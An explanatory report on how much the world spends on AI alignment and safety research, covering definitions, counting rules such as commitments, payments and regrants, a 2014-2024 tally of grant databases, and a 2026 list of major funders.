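# How Much the World Spends on Aligning Human-Level AI, and How the Spending Is Counted

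## What alignment research is and what counts as spending on it

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. The problem is hardest for systems at least as capable as people, because people can no longer easily check the systems' work. Charities, governments, companies and universities pay for this research, and nobody keeps official accounts of the spending.

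Published totals range from tens of millions of dollars a year to billions. At the low end, the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated in January 2025) uses his estimate as a starting point. Towards the high end, one foundation alone, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Some of the gap comes from six years of growth, and the rest from people counting different things by different rules.

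### Human-level AI, alignment and AI safety

Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some research on it only tries to predict when it will arrive. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, granted $250,000 to the organisation AI Impacts for a survey on when AI will exceed human performance. The *Overview* includes this grant among its examples of AI safety funding, although the survey does not itself help align AI.

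Alignment is narrower, though its definition varies. The *Overview* defines it as designing systems that follow their users' intentions and behave beneficially. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that the AI should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. Spending on research into monitoring or stopping a system whose aims have gone wrong therefore fits the British definition, but a strict reader of the *Overview*'s wording could leave it out. Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, fits both definitions. Its staff plan to use today's AI systems to do part of the reasoning in alignment theory, and to run small and medium-sized experiments. They hope either to become more confident that a very capable system is aligned or to find out what the obstacles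 are.

Most databases use the wider category of AI safety, which includes alignment and, depending on the source, work on misuse, testing, governance and the training of new researchers. The FTX fund also gave $30,000 for prizes in adversarial robustness at a computer-vision conference. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered the input to fool it, such as by changing a few pixels in a picture. This is safety work by any ordinary definition, but it is useful even without human-level AI.

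Researchers disagree about how broad the category should be. The *Overview* restricts it to research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to tying the field to existential risk. They argue that doing so excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons and creates resistance among people who doubt the catastrophic predictions.

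Their evidence is a literature review. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed papers for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations outward from 11 influential works. Of the 2,783 papers this produced, they kept 383, excluding those that were not mainly about AI, had no stated safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain. They found eight kinds of risk in these papers. The most common was noise and outliers, where a model fails on corrupted or unusual data. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an agent will let people correct it. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where a good deal of alignment work appears. Still, anyone who adopts this definition will count a lot of reliability engineering for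 present-day systems, which makes it a poor measure of how much people spend to prepare for human-level AI, even if it describes a field fairly.

### Capability research and work that serves both ends

Capability research tries to make AI systems more powerful. In economic models, it is clearly separate from safety research. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an AI company divides its compute (the processing power of its chips) three ways. Capability research advances the frontier, safety research builds knowledge that reduces later danger, and customers use the rest.

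Some projects are dual-use research, meaning they advance both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so that it produces more of what they prefer. The *Overview* credits OpenAI with the method as a contribution to safety, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also include work on this kind of training among safety papers. But the method also made chatbots helpful enough to sell. If a company spends $100 million on such training, a count of safety spending could include all of it, none of it, or some fraction, and there is no agreed fraction.

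Better records would only partly help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job by type and hours of chip use, then sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. The second category would include serving customers, so it would have to be divided further to get a figure for safety, which would raise the same arguments about what counts as safety.

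### Who pays, and what they publish

Philanthropic funds publish the most about their spending. Each entry in the old Open Philanthropy database gave a grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Outsiders can add up such entries, but they can't get a complete total from them. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for funding charitable projects, noted in November 2026 that Coefficient Giving's public database still lacked its $160 million grant to Resolution, four months after the announcement. The listed total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds had also dropped by $12 million within two weeks, apparently because staff re-date or reclassify entries. Other funders publish much less. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not yet listed the AI grants it was finalising in June.

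Governments usually announce a programme's size and, later, its grantees, as the UK has done for its Alignment Project. But foundations and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, also fund the project, and according to Manifund the amount from each backer is not public. Counting the whole fund as government spending would therefore overstate the UK government's contribution.

AI companies pay for safety research out of their own budgets, and outsiders see little of this spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides company spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the remainder. Epoch AI has no separate category for safety, and it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Anthropic has since begun to report how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The safety figure is a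 share of research compute during one week of July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company calls the figure conservative and adds that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. It also notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements. A percentage of compute is useful, but adding it to grant totals requires knowing what the compute cost.

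Universities don't publish accounts of their alignment spending. Their money comes largely from public research councils and from the same foundations that already appear in the grant databases. The *Overview* estimates the academic contribution, but its upper bound is nearly 300 times its lower bound. The lower bound includes only academics connected with effective altruism, the movement behind much of the philanthropy, while the upper bound includes others as well.

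### Promises, payments and regrants

A commitment is money promised, while a disbursement is money paid out. Coefficient Giving states its yearly figures as commitments. Its $160 million commitment to Resolution, for example, consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs, so Resolution may receive less than the full amount.

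Pledges are an even looser measure of spending. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation made a very large combined pledge to health and "AI resilience". Five months later, Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that details of specific grant programmes were still to come. Manifund, citing Inside Philanthropy, notes that the foundation's spending goal for the year refers to approved agreements, not cash. By late September 2026 the foundation had paid out roughly a quarter of what it had approved across all its programmes. Grants that have been paid can also be returned. Many recipients had to return theirs after FTX failed, so the *Overview* excludes anything the FTX fund gave after 1 August 2022.

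Annual totals also depend on how multi-year grants are counted. In 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Counting the whole grant in 2021 makes spending appear to jump that year and fall in 2022, though the centre may have spent the same amount in both. Spreading it evenly gives $2.2 million a year. A running total of everything a funder has given since it began hides these jumps, but it cannot show a decline because it never falls. It can also lead readers to carelessly compare one funder's lifetime giving with another's giving in a single year.

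Regranting means that one fund gives money to another, which passes it on. If both report the full amount, the same money is counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, got about half its money from Open Philanthropy, so the *Overview* subtracts those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total. Manifund leaves such repeats in its table with a warning, because it thinks they do not change the overall picture much. Government funding can also be counted twice, since $5 million of the money in an AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation came from Open Philanthropy.

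Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among that research organisation's backers. All three report their own giving, so adding FAR.AI's figure to theirs would count their grants twice. One way to avoid this is to count money only where it ends up. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a mapping project for the research programme MATS, looked for every organisation in the field and recorded or estimated each one's staff numbers and yearly spending. This method counts each dollar once, provided the counter subtracts any money an organisation passes on to others.

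Spending inside a company needs a different method. The *Overview* multiplies the estimated size of a safety team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover taxes, insurance, offices and compute. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. By this method, a team of 20 people earning $300,000 each costs $12 million a year. If the team also used $50 million worth of its employer's chips, the true figure would be about five times as high. The *Overview* acknowledges that its estimate is probably low for this reason.

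### One grant, several totals

A hypothetical grant shows how much a total can vary depending on which of these rules is used. A foundation promises a research institute $10 million over five years and pays it $2 million a year. Each year, the institute spends $1 million on its own alignment research and regrants the other $1 million to groups that run training courses for new safety researchers.

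| Counting rule | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, regrants removed | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Commitments, regrants counted again | $11m | $1m | $15m |
| Payments, regrants removed | $2m | $2m | $10m |
| Payments, regrants counted again | $3m | $3m | $15m |
| Payments, alignment research only | $1m | $1m | $5m |

The total for the first year ranges from $1 million to $11 million, and the only arithmetical mistake behind that range is counting the regrants twice. If the institute promised all its regrants at the start, the double-counted commitments for that year would reach $15 million. Funding falls sharply after the first year when measured by commitments but stays constant when measured by payments. Over five years, the timing of commitments and payments no longer affects the total, which still ranges from $5 million to $15 million because of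 double counting and the definition of the work.

### Why a total needs a denominator

Even a clear total is hard to judge without a comparison. Ten million dollars is a lot for a university department but very little for a large AI company. Dividing the total by another quantity, called the denominator, gives a share, and the right denominator depends on the question.

Dividing safety spending by AI investment shows how much goes to safety for each dollar that goes to building AI. This share also changes when investment changes. If safety spending doubled from $1 million to $2 million while AI investment rose from $100 million to $400 million, the share would fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, even though safety work had twice the money. In a market crash, the share could rise without any increase in safety spending.

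World GDP, the value of everything the world produces in a year, changes far more slowly. It was about $118 trillion in 2025, so $1.18 billion of spending is a thousandth of 1 per cent. Dividing spending by world GDP gives the share of its output that the world gives up for this purpose, which can be compared with what societies give up to reduce other dangers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, makes such a comparison with Covid-19. In that case the United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of its GDP, through lost economic activity, against a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. A ratio of safety spending to chip purchases could not support that comparison, because chip purchases have no equivalent in a pandemic.

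## Adding up grant databases, 2014 to 2024

In the mid-2010s, AI safety was small enough for one person to list nearly every organisation in it. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped to start Open Philanthropy, published a background study in 2015 called *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. It named two research institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each with a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, to distribute to researchers.

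### Estimates for 2014 to 2020

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an AI Impacts post that first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, Seb Farquhar estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the 2017 figure as about $9 million. Most of the difference is probably a $1 million guess for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Farquhar used that guess only when he broke the total down by type of work.

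He counted organisations that explicitly tried to reduce existential risk from machines more intelligent than people. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share. He left out computer scientists who worked on related problems for other reasons, and people working on near-term AI policy. He included companies, guessing from conversations how much time researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain spent on safety. He costed each full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. At that rate, DeepMind's three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016 cost about $1 million a year.

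Farquhar also tried to count money in the year when the work was done. For the grants that FLI made after Musk's gift, he assumed that no money was spent in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. If he had counted Musk's $10 million when it arrived, his 2015 total would have been about $13 million, and his 2016 total, which includes more than $2 million of those grants, would have fallen to about $4 million. He warned that spending could grow faster than the amount of work done. In his figures, a researcher who moved from a thinly funded nonprofit to OpenAI cost about ten times as much, but did not necessarily get more done.

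80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), from a charity that gives careers advice, starts from the donors instead. It estimates that effective altruism spent $40 million on AI risk in 2019, about a tenth of the $416 million the movement gave to all causes. Open Philanthropy often pays for three years or more at once, so 80,000 Hours averaged its grants from 2017 to 2019. It guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to building the movement, and assigned part of this to AI based on its impressions. The estimate leaves out company teams and donors outside the movement. 80,000 Hours also valued the time of about 430 highly committed people working on AI at $43 million, guessing $100,000 for each person. The two figures add up to $83 million, but this is not total spending, because the second estimates what people's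 time might be worth rather than what anyone paid for it.

Spending surely grew between 2017 and 2019, but the estimates of $10.5 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019 are too different in method to measure the increase. Farquhar made the first as a forecast in February 2017, called it a very loose guess, and counted money as organisations spent it. The second, from 80,000 Hours, counts grants and is a three-year average that includes 2017.

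The estimates for 2020 are even rougher. Toby Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million appeared in his book *The Precipice* early that year, so it cannot be a count of the year's grants. Benjamin Hilton, in a 2022 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, put 2020 spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million, the top of Ord's range. He estimated spending on capabilities at between $1 billion and $340 billion a year, using the whole AI sector's 2021 revenue as the upper figure. He added that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the spending on safety. But $1 billion is 20 times $50 million, and a ratio of 100 requires a safety figure of $10 million, the bottom of Ord's range, so the profile in effect uses two estimates that differ by a factor of five.

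### McAleese's tally

Stephen McAleese published the *Overview* in July 2023 and last revised it in January 2025. He used the main funds' grant databases to add up, by year, the grants for research on risks from advanced AI. Most of the money came from four funds. Open Philanthropy was the largest, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The others were the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, whose grants McAleese found in an archived copy of its database.

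McAleese subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, which came to about 40 per cent of that fund's money in 2022 and to $3.1 million in 2023. This lowers the total by only a few per cent. Some smaller amounts may still be counted twice, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund and members of Giving What We Can have also given to the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can's members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and McAleese adds $1 million a year for them in a separate list.

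The table shows his figures for the four funds. Those for 2022 come from the original version, and the later ones from his updates.

| AI safety grants | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73m | $46m | $63.6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7m | $30m | $13.2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5m | $4.3m | $4m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | closed | closed |
| Sum | $117m | $80.3m | $80.8m |

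The totals for 2023 and 2024 are almost the same because Open Philanthropy's grants rose by 38 per cent while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell by more than half. McAleese counted only the share of these funds' grants that he judged to be for AI safety. For the Long-Term Future Fund, that share was about half in 2022, two-thirds in 2023 and three-quarters in 2024. So the fund's amount in the table hardly changed, although its total giving fell from about $10 million to $5.4 million.

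For 2024 McAleese added $30.4 million from smaller or newer sources, which brought his total to $111.2 million. The largest of these sources were a $10 million programme at the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI to outside researchers. He put FLI at $5 million, an industry-backed AI Safety Fund at $3 million, Manifund at $1.5 million and all other sources at $1 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for 57 per cent of the total.

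Funding rose in 2024 from a comparable 2023 total of about $93 million. That 2023 total consists of the $80.3 million in the table and about $13 million from sources beyond the main funds. The original version lists about $45 million from those other sources, but $32 million of it is an estimate of what four companies spent on their own safety staff, which the 2024 total doesn't include. Counting the full $45 million would bring 2023 to roughly $125 million and make 2024 look like a decline.

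A reader had earlier forecast $189 million for 2024 in a comment under the tally. That forecast included $50 million for AI companies and a British government taskforce, neither of which is in McAleese's total. The reader also expected $16 million more from Open Philanthropy and $25 million more from FLI than McAleese later found.

His Open Philanthropy figures can be checked against the funder's own. McAleese found $336 million in AI safety grants up to the end of 2023, and adding 2024 brings the total to about $400 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the web page of its AI programme, gave a running total of more than $450 million by May 2025. The difference could come from a few months of new grants or a slightly wider definition, since the programme also pays for policy work and for bringing new people into the field. Either way, McAleese seems to have counted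 most of this funder's AI safety grants.

### Why the yearly figures jump

Open Philanthropy makes few grants and many of them are large, so the date of a single award can change a year's total. In 2023 it gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI, $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a group that studies how language models work inside. Together these grants made up 29 per cent of its total for the year. McAleese counts the full amount of each grant in the year it was awarded, including the five-year grant to the Berkeley centre CHAI in 2021. If the three 2023 grants had been awarded a few weeks later, in 2024, Open Philanthropy's funding would have appeared to more than double, from $32.5 million in 2023 to $77.1 million in 2024.

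Averaging over several years removes much of this noise. From 2022 to 2024, Open Philanthropy's grants averaged $61 million a year, and grants from all four funds together averaged $93 million. The 80,000 Hours figure of $40 million is also mostly a three-year average, so comparing it with the $93 million is fairer than comparing single years. The comparison suggests that philanthropic funding somewhat more than doubled in five years.

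McAleese smooths his chart differently, with an exponential moving average. Each year's smoothed value is 40 per cent of that year's funding plus 60 per cent of the previous year's smoothed value. He adopted these weights after a reader pointed out that the earlier ones counted recent years too little. Smoothing makes the line easier to read but delays its response to changes in funding. The FTX Future Fund's $32 million adds $12.8 million to the smoothed value for 2022, $7.7 million to the value for 2023 and $4.6 million to the value for 2024, when the fund had been closed for more than a year.

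The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. McAleese estimates that it had given $32 million to AI safety by August, nearly three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave in the whole year. Its largest grants included $5 million to the research group Ought for Elicit, an AI tool that helps people with research, and $1.5 million to the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund shut down.

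The $32 million figure for FTX excludes grants from the fund's last months, which many recipients had to return. McAleese warns that the figure could still be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants it listed. The four-fund total fell by 31 per cent between 2022 and 2023 with FTX included, and by 6 per cent without it. Most of the decline therefore came from losing one donor that had been giving for half a year.

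A separate series on grants for all causes shows the same break. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) describes a steady downward trend in effective altruist grantmaking since 2022 and the end of FTX. This is weak evidence of a decline in AI safety funding, because the series also covers global health and pandemics, its compiler suspected that money was moving from global health towards AI, and data added later changed some of the conclusions.

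Gifts from people who had suddenly become rich through cryptocurrency caused another kind of jump. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it another $4 million. The original chart left out such gifts because it covered only the main funds. The updated chart has a category for them, which includes $25 million to FLI.

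The chart still excludes the largest gift, $665 million in cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021. That is almost twice what McAleese found Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety up to 2023, and including it would make every other year on the chart look tiny. Leaving it out is also hard to defend, since FLI makes grants from the money. One reader valued the gift at more than $500 million and proposed counting 10 per cent of it each year, or about $50 million. Another supposed that FLI could sell the coins for $300 million and would spend the money over ten years, which gives $30 million a year. McAleese used the grant programmes that FLI announced in 2024 to arrive at $5 million a year. None of these figures measures the size of the gift, but the last is the most useful for counting yearly spending because it is based on what FLI did with the money.

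The *Overview* sums up the whole series as an average rise of about $13 million a year. An average of yearly changes depends only on the first and last years, because everything in between cancels out:

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

Here x₀ is funding in the first year and xₙ is funding n years later, and dividing by n gives the average yearly rise. Suppose the four funds started from almost nothing in 2014. If the series ends in 2022, the average rise is 117 ÷ 8, or about $15 million a year. If it ends in 2024, the average is 81 ÷ 10, or about $8 million, even though the first eight years are the same. The $13 million average therefore doesn't show the 2022 peak or the two flat years after it. McAleese gives the same $13 million in the original and the update, although the later chart covers more years and donors, so he may not have recalculated it.

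### The estimate for universities

Grant databases show what charities give to universities, but not what universities and public research councils themselves spend on AI safety. McAleese estimated that spending separately, and his model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year.

The upper figure depends on academics outside effective altruism, and Gavin Leech, another writer on the subject, had argued that their contribution is large. Academia is huge, and many academics study how to make AI systems transparent or robust, or how to keep them safe while they learn by trial and error. Even if most of this work has little to do with human-level AI and only a small fraction of its cost should be counted, the total is so large that this fraction can equal everything effective altruists spend.

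Uncertainty about the cost of a graduate student explains very little of the range. A US fellowship programme that McAleese describes spends about $98 million on some 2,000 graduate students, or $49,000 each. A British programme had about $150 million for at least 500 four-year doctorates, or at most $75,000 per student per year. At these rates, $220,000 pays for three to five students and $64 million for roughly 850 to 1,300. The cost per student varies by a factor of about 1.5, but the ends of the range differ by a factor of 290, so nearly all of the difference must come from deciding whose work counts as AI safety.

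McAleese's best guess is $1 million a year, close to the bottom of the range. He leaves out teaching, campuses, and any research that effective altruist funds already pay for, which in his view includes most of the academic groups that work on AI safety. Removing those groups is right, since their grants are already in the tally. But that still leaves the question of whether to count the work of a professor who studies robustness on a government grant and has never thought about human-level AI. Counting all such work could raise the $1 million to $64 million, which would increase the 2023 total by half, from about $125 million to nearly $190 million.

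### What the grant databases leave out

A tally like this can include only what funders publish, and they often publish late. McAleese counted 2024 grants in January 2025, when some were probably not yet public. FLI had not released a summary of its grants for the year, so he worked from its announcements.

Private donations are harder to track. McAleese estimates that individuals give at least $1 million a year, but the two gifts to MIRI in 2021 came to almost $20 million. Donors who give directly to a research group don't have to disclose it, so the gift becomes public only if the group reports it. The totals also include little government spending. The *Overview* counts the American programme, and the updated text describes a British taskforce that received £100 million in 2023, but McAleese did not add it to his 2024 total.

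McAleese also deliberately left out some funders, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. He considered it small and thought that much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Leaving it out was reasonable then but would not be now. According to Manifund, Longview gave $60 million in 2025, Macroscopic gave $30 million, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $15 million. The last two are not listed in McAleese's 2024 table. Together the three gave about $105 million, nearly as much as his total for all sources in 2024, though some of Longview's money may still repeat grants from other funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four funds on which he built the tally, has since become the Transformative AI Fund and gave $1.2 million in 2025.

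## The 2026 list of funders

In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than three times McAleese's total for all sources in 2024. It comes first in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of thirteen funders that Manifund first published in the summer of 2026 and last revised on 1 November. The list gives no totals, but its columns add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The totals were similar in the summer version, at roughly $550 million and $1.8 billion, although several individual figures have since changed a great deal.

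| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 (summer version) | Expected in 2026 (November version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | $64m |
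| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | $45m |
| Smaller funders | $32m | $43m | $93m |
| Sum | $566m | $1,793m | $1,852m |

Longview's figure for 2026 fell by $150 million between the two versions, while new or higher figures for other funders added about $210 million. The first five funders in the table account for 89 per cent of the November total for 2026. Their figures are all plans or estimates, so the accuracy of the total depends largely on how accurate those are.

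### What Coefficient's $1 billion rests on

Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of all public grants from two Coefficient funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund accounts for $324.3 million, and a fund for global catastrophic risks for $85 million. These grants pay for much more than alignment. For example, Coefficient's open calls for proposals invite applications for training courses, coworking spaces, media projects and events on effective altruism.

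Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, $58 million less than Manifund's figure. Manifund notes that $351 million is still more than the total on the AI fund's public list, and takes this as a sign that the list is incomplete. It may be, but Coefficient could also be counting some of the second fund's grants as field-building.

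The $1 billion figure for 2026 comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post by Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient. He expected about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also expected additional grants from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises.

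Coefficient's September statement supports the figure. By then, Coefficient had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics, but Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately, and those had already passed $150 million. The statement also gives $168 million for AI safety in 2024, well over twice what McAleese found for that year, so Coefficient either uses a wider definition or counts grants that he could not see.

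Outsiders can't yet check the $1 billion grant by grant. In Manifund's November update, the two funds' public lists totalled only $287 million for 2026. They left out the Resolution grant and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if their aims have gone wrong. They also left out $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Adding these three grants to the lists' total gives about $527 million. Coefficient had either not published the rest or not yet committed it.

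Much of the money will also last well beyond 2026. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three. The two grants total $138 million, or about $58 million a year if spread evenly. The category also includes work other than alignment research, such as the benchmarks, data and research on the economics of AI that Epoch AI's grant pays for.

Coefficient does not seem short of money. Observer put Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion, so $1 billion for AI would be about a tenth of them. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a separate commitment from Coefficient that is not for AI.

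According to Muehlhauser, the real limit is staff. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A reader who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this. That fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The reader named five organisations that could use another $10 million.

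Muehlhauser replied that some groups were waiting for a review, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for new organisations, which takes longer than judging applications. By September, Coefficient had cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant, and it approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. The August total suggests that these changes worked, though Coefficient still says staff time is its main constraint.

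Some of Coefficient's spending is hard to assign to a single cause. It also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its own policy funding free of any financial interest. The foundation says Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027. A researcher could count the same money as AI safety spending when Coefficient buys the shares and as health spending when it gives them away.

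### How much of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for model safety

The OpenAI Foundation has the second-largest figure for 2026, with very little published detail to support it. The foundation gave away $40.5 million in 2025, but its figure for that year is zero because the money went to 208 community groups for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025).

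For 2026, Manifund estimated $250 million from two statements by the foundation. One was a plan to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. The other was in *Resilience in the age of AI*, where Zaremba, who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, wrote in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By coincidence, the foundation set aside the same amount, $250 million, in May for research on AI and the economy, but *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) shows that this is a separate programme.

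Most of the foundation's announced money is for other things. In March, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* divided the $1 billion among life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, the $250 million for economic research in May, and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits in October. By late September its announced commitments totalled $815 million, according to Inside Philanthropy, which Manifund cites. The $130 million for AI resilience would be 16 per cent of that.

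Even the AI resilience programme is mostly not about making AI systems safe. In March it covered biosecurity, children and AI model safety, and by June Zaremba had added cybersecurity. He defines model safety as work on whether systems are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. This is close to alignment, although Taylor also includes independent testing and industry standards in model safety. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team saw technical alignment as the main way to make AI benefit society, and that the foundation now sees it as one part of the task.

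The foundation has not published how it divides the $130 million. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, or 4 per cent of the $815 million, but the true share could be well above or below that. Work on biosecurity may have started earlier, because the foundation named someone to lead it in July but was still advertising for a model safety programme officer in November. If the $33 million figure were right and only model safety were counted, the list's total for 2026 would fall from $1.85 billion to about $1.63 billion.

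The foundation could afford far more than the $250 million. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than 600 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

### Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis

Much of the money that Longview reports comes from the accounts of the donors it advises. Longview also runs private funds, but it sends reports on them only to donors, as *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains. One exception is Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, which reports that the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025. That leaves most of the $60 million on Manifund's list for 2025 without a public breakdown.

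The summer estimate for 2026 came from a counter on Longview's website. The counter stood at $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June. Doubling the $177 million difference gives about $350 million for the year. This assumes that the second half would match the first, which is a strong assumption because one rich client can move the number by tens of millions.

Manifund has since switched to $200 million, a goal from a Longview recruitment page that is no longer online. The new figure is hard to reconcile with the old one. If the counter measured AI money moved in those six months, Longview had already reached 88 per cent of its goal by June, and $200 million is probably too low. The counter may instead have included nuclear weapons work or older gifts, which would make it a poor basis for an AI estimate. More recently, Longview wrote only that it expected 2026 to be "substantially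 bigger" than 2025, when it directed more than $75 million across all its causes.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare as well as reason and democracy. Manifund counts the full $100 million as AI safety funding, but the real figure must be lower unless Macroscopic stops funding everything else. The part for alignment could be quite small, because Macroscopic's AI work covers misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems, which concerns their interests rather than whether they do what people want.

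The Astralis Foundation, which pools donations in Britain and Sweden, was not on the summer list. In an August job advertisement, it wrote that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026, planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, and aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027. This suggests that the 2026 figure is largely money raised, with many of the grants to follow a year later. Astralis mainly funds governance and international cooperation in Europe and Asia. Its 2025 column is blank, although it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so the list may also exaggerate its growth.

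### The funds that pool several donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 figure is better supported than those of the larger funders because the fund publishes its recommendations. It had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main round. In September it announced recommendations of about $65 million, then cut the total by $1.4 million within two weeks. Three smaller rounds were still to come. They cover climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so little of their money is likely to go to AI.

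The fund's giving has grown because it has a second donor. Jaan Tallinn supplied $34.1 million of the main round, about the same as the fund's total for 2025. Moskovitz, who had not taken part in earlier rounds, supplied the other $29 million.

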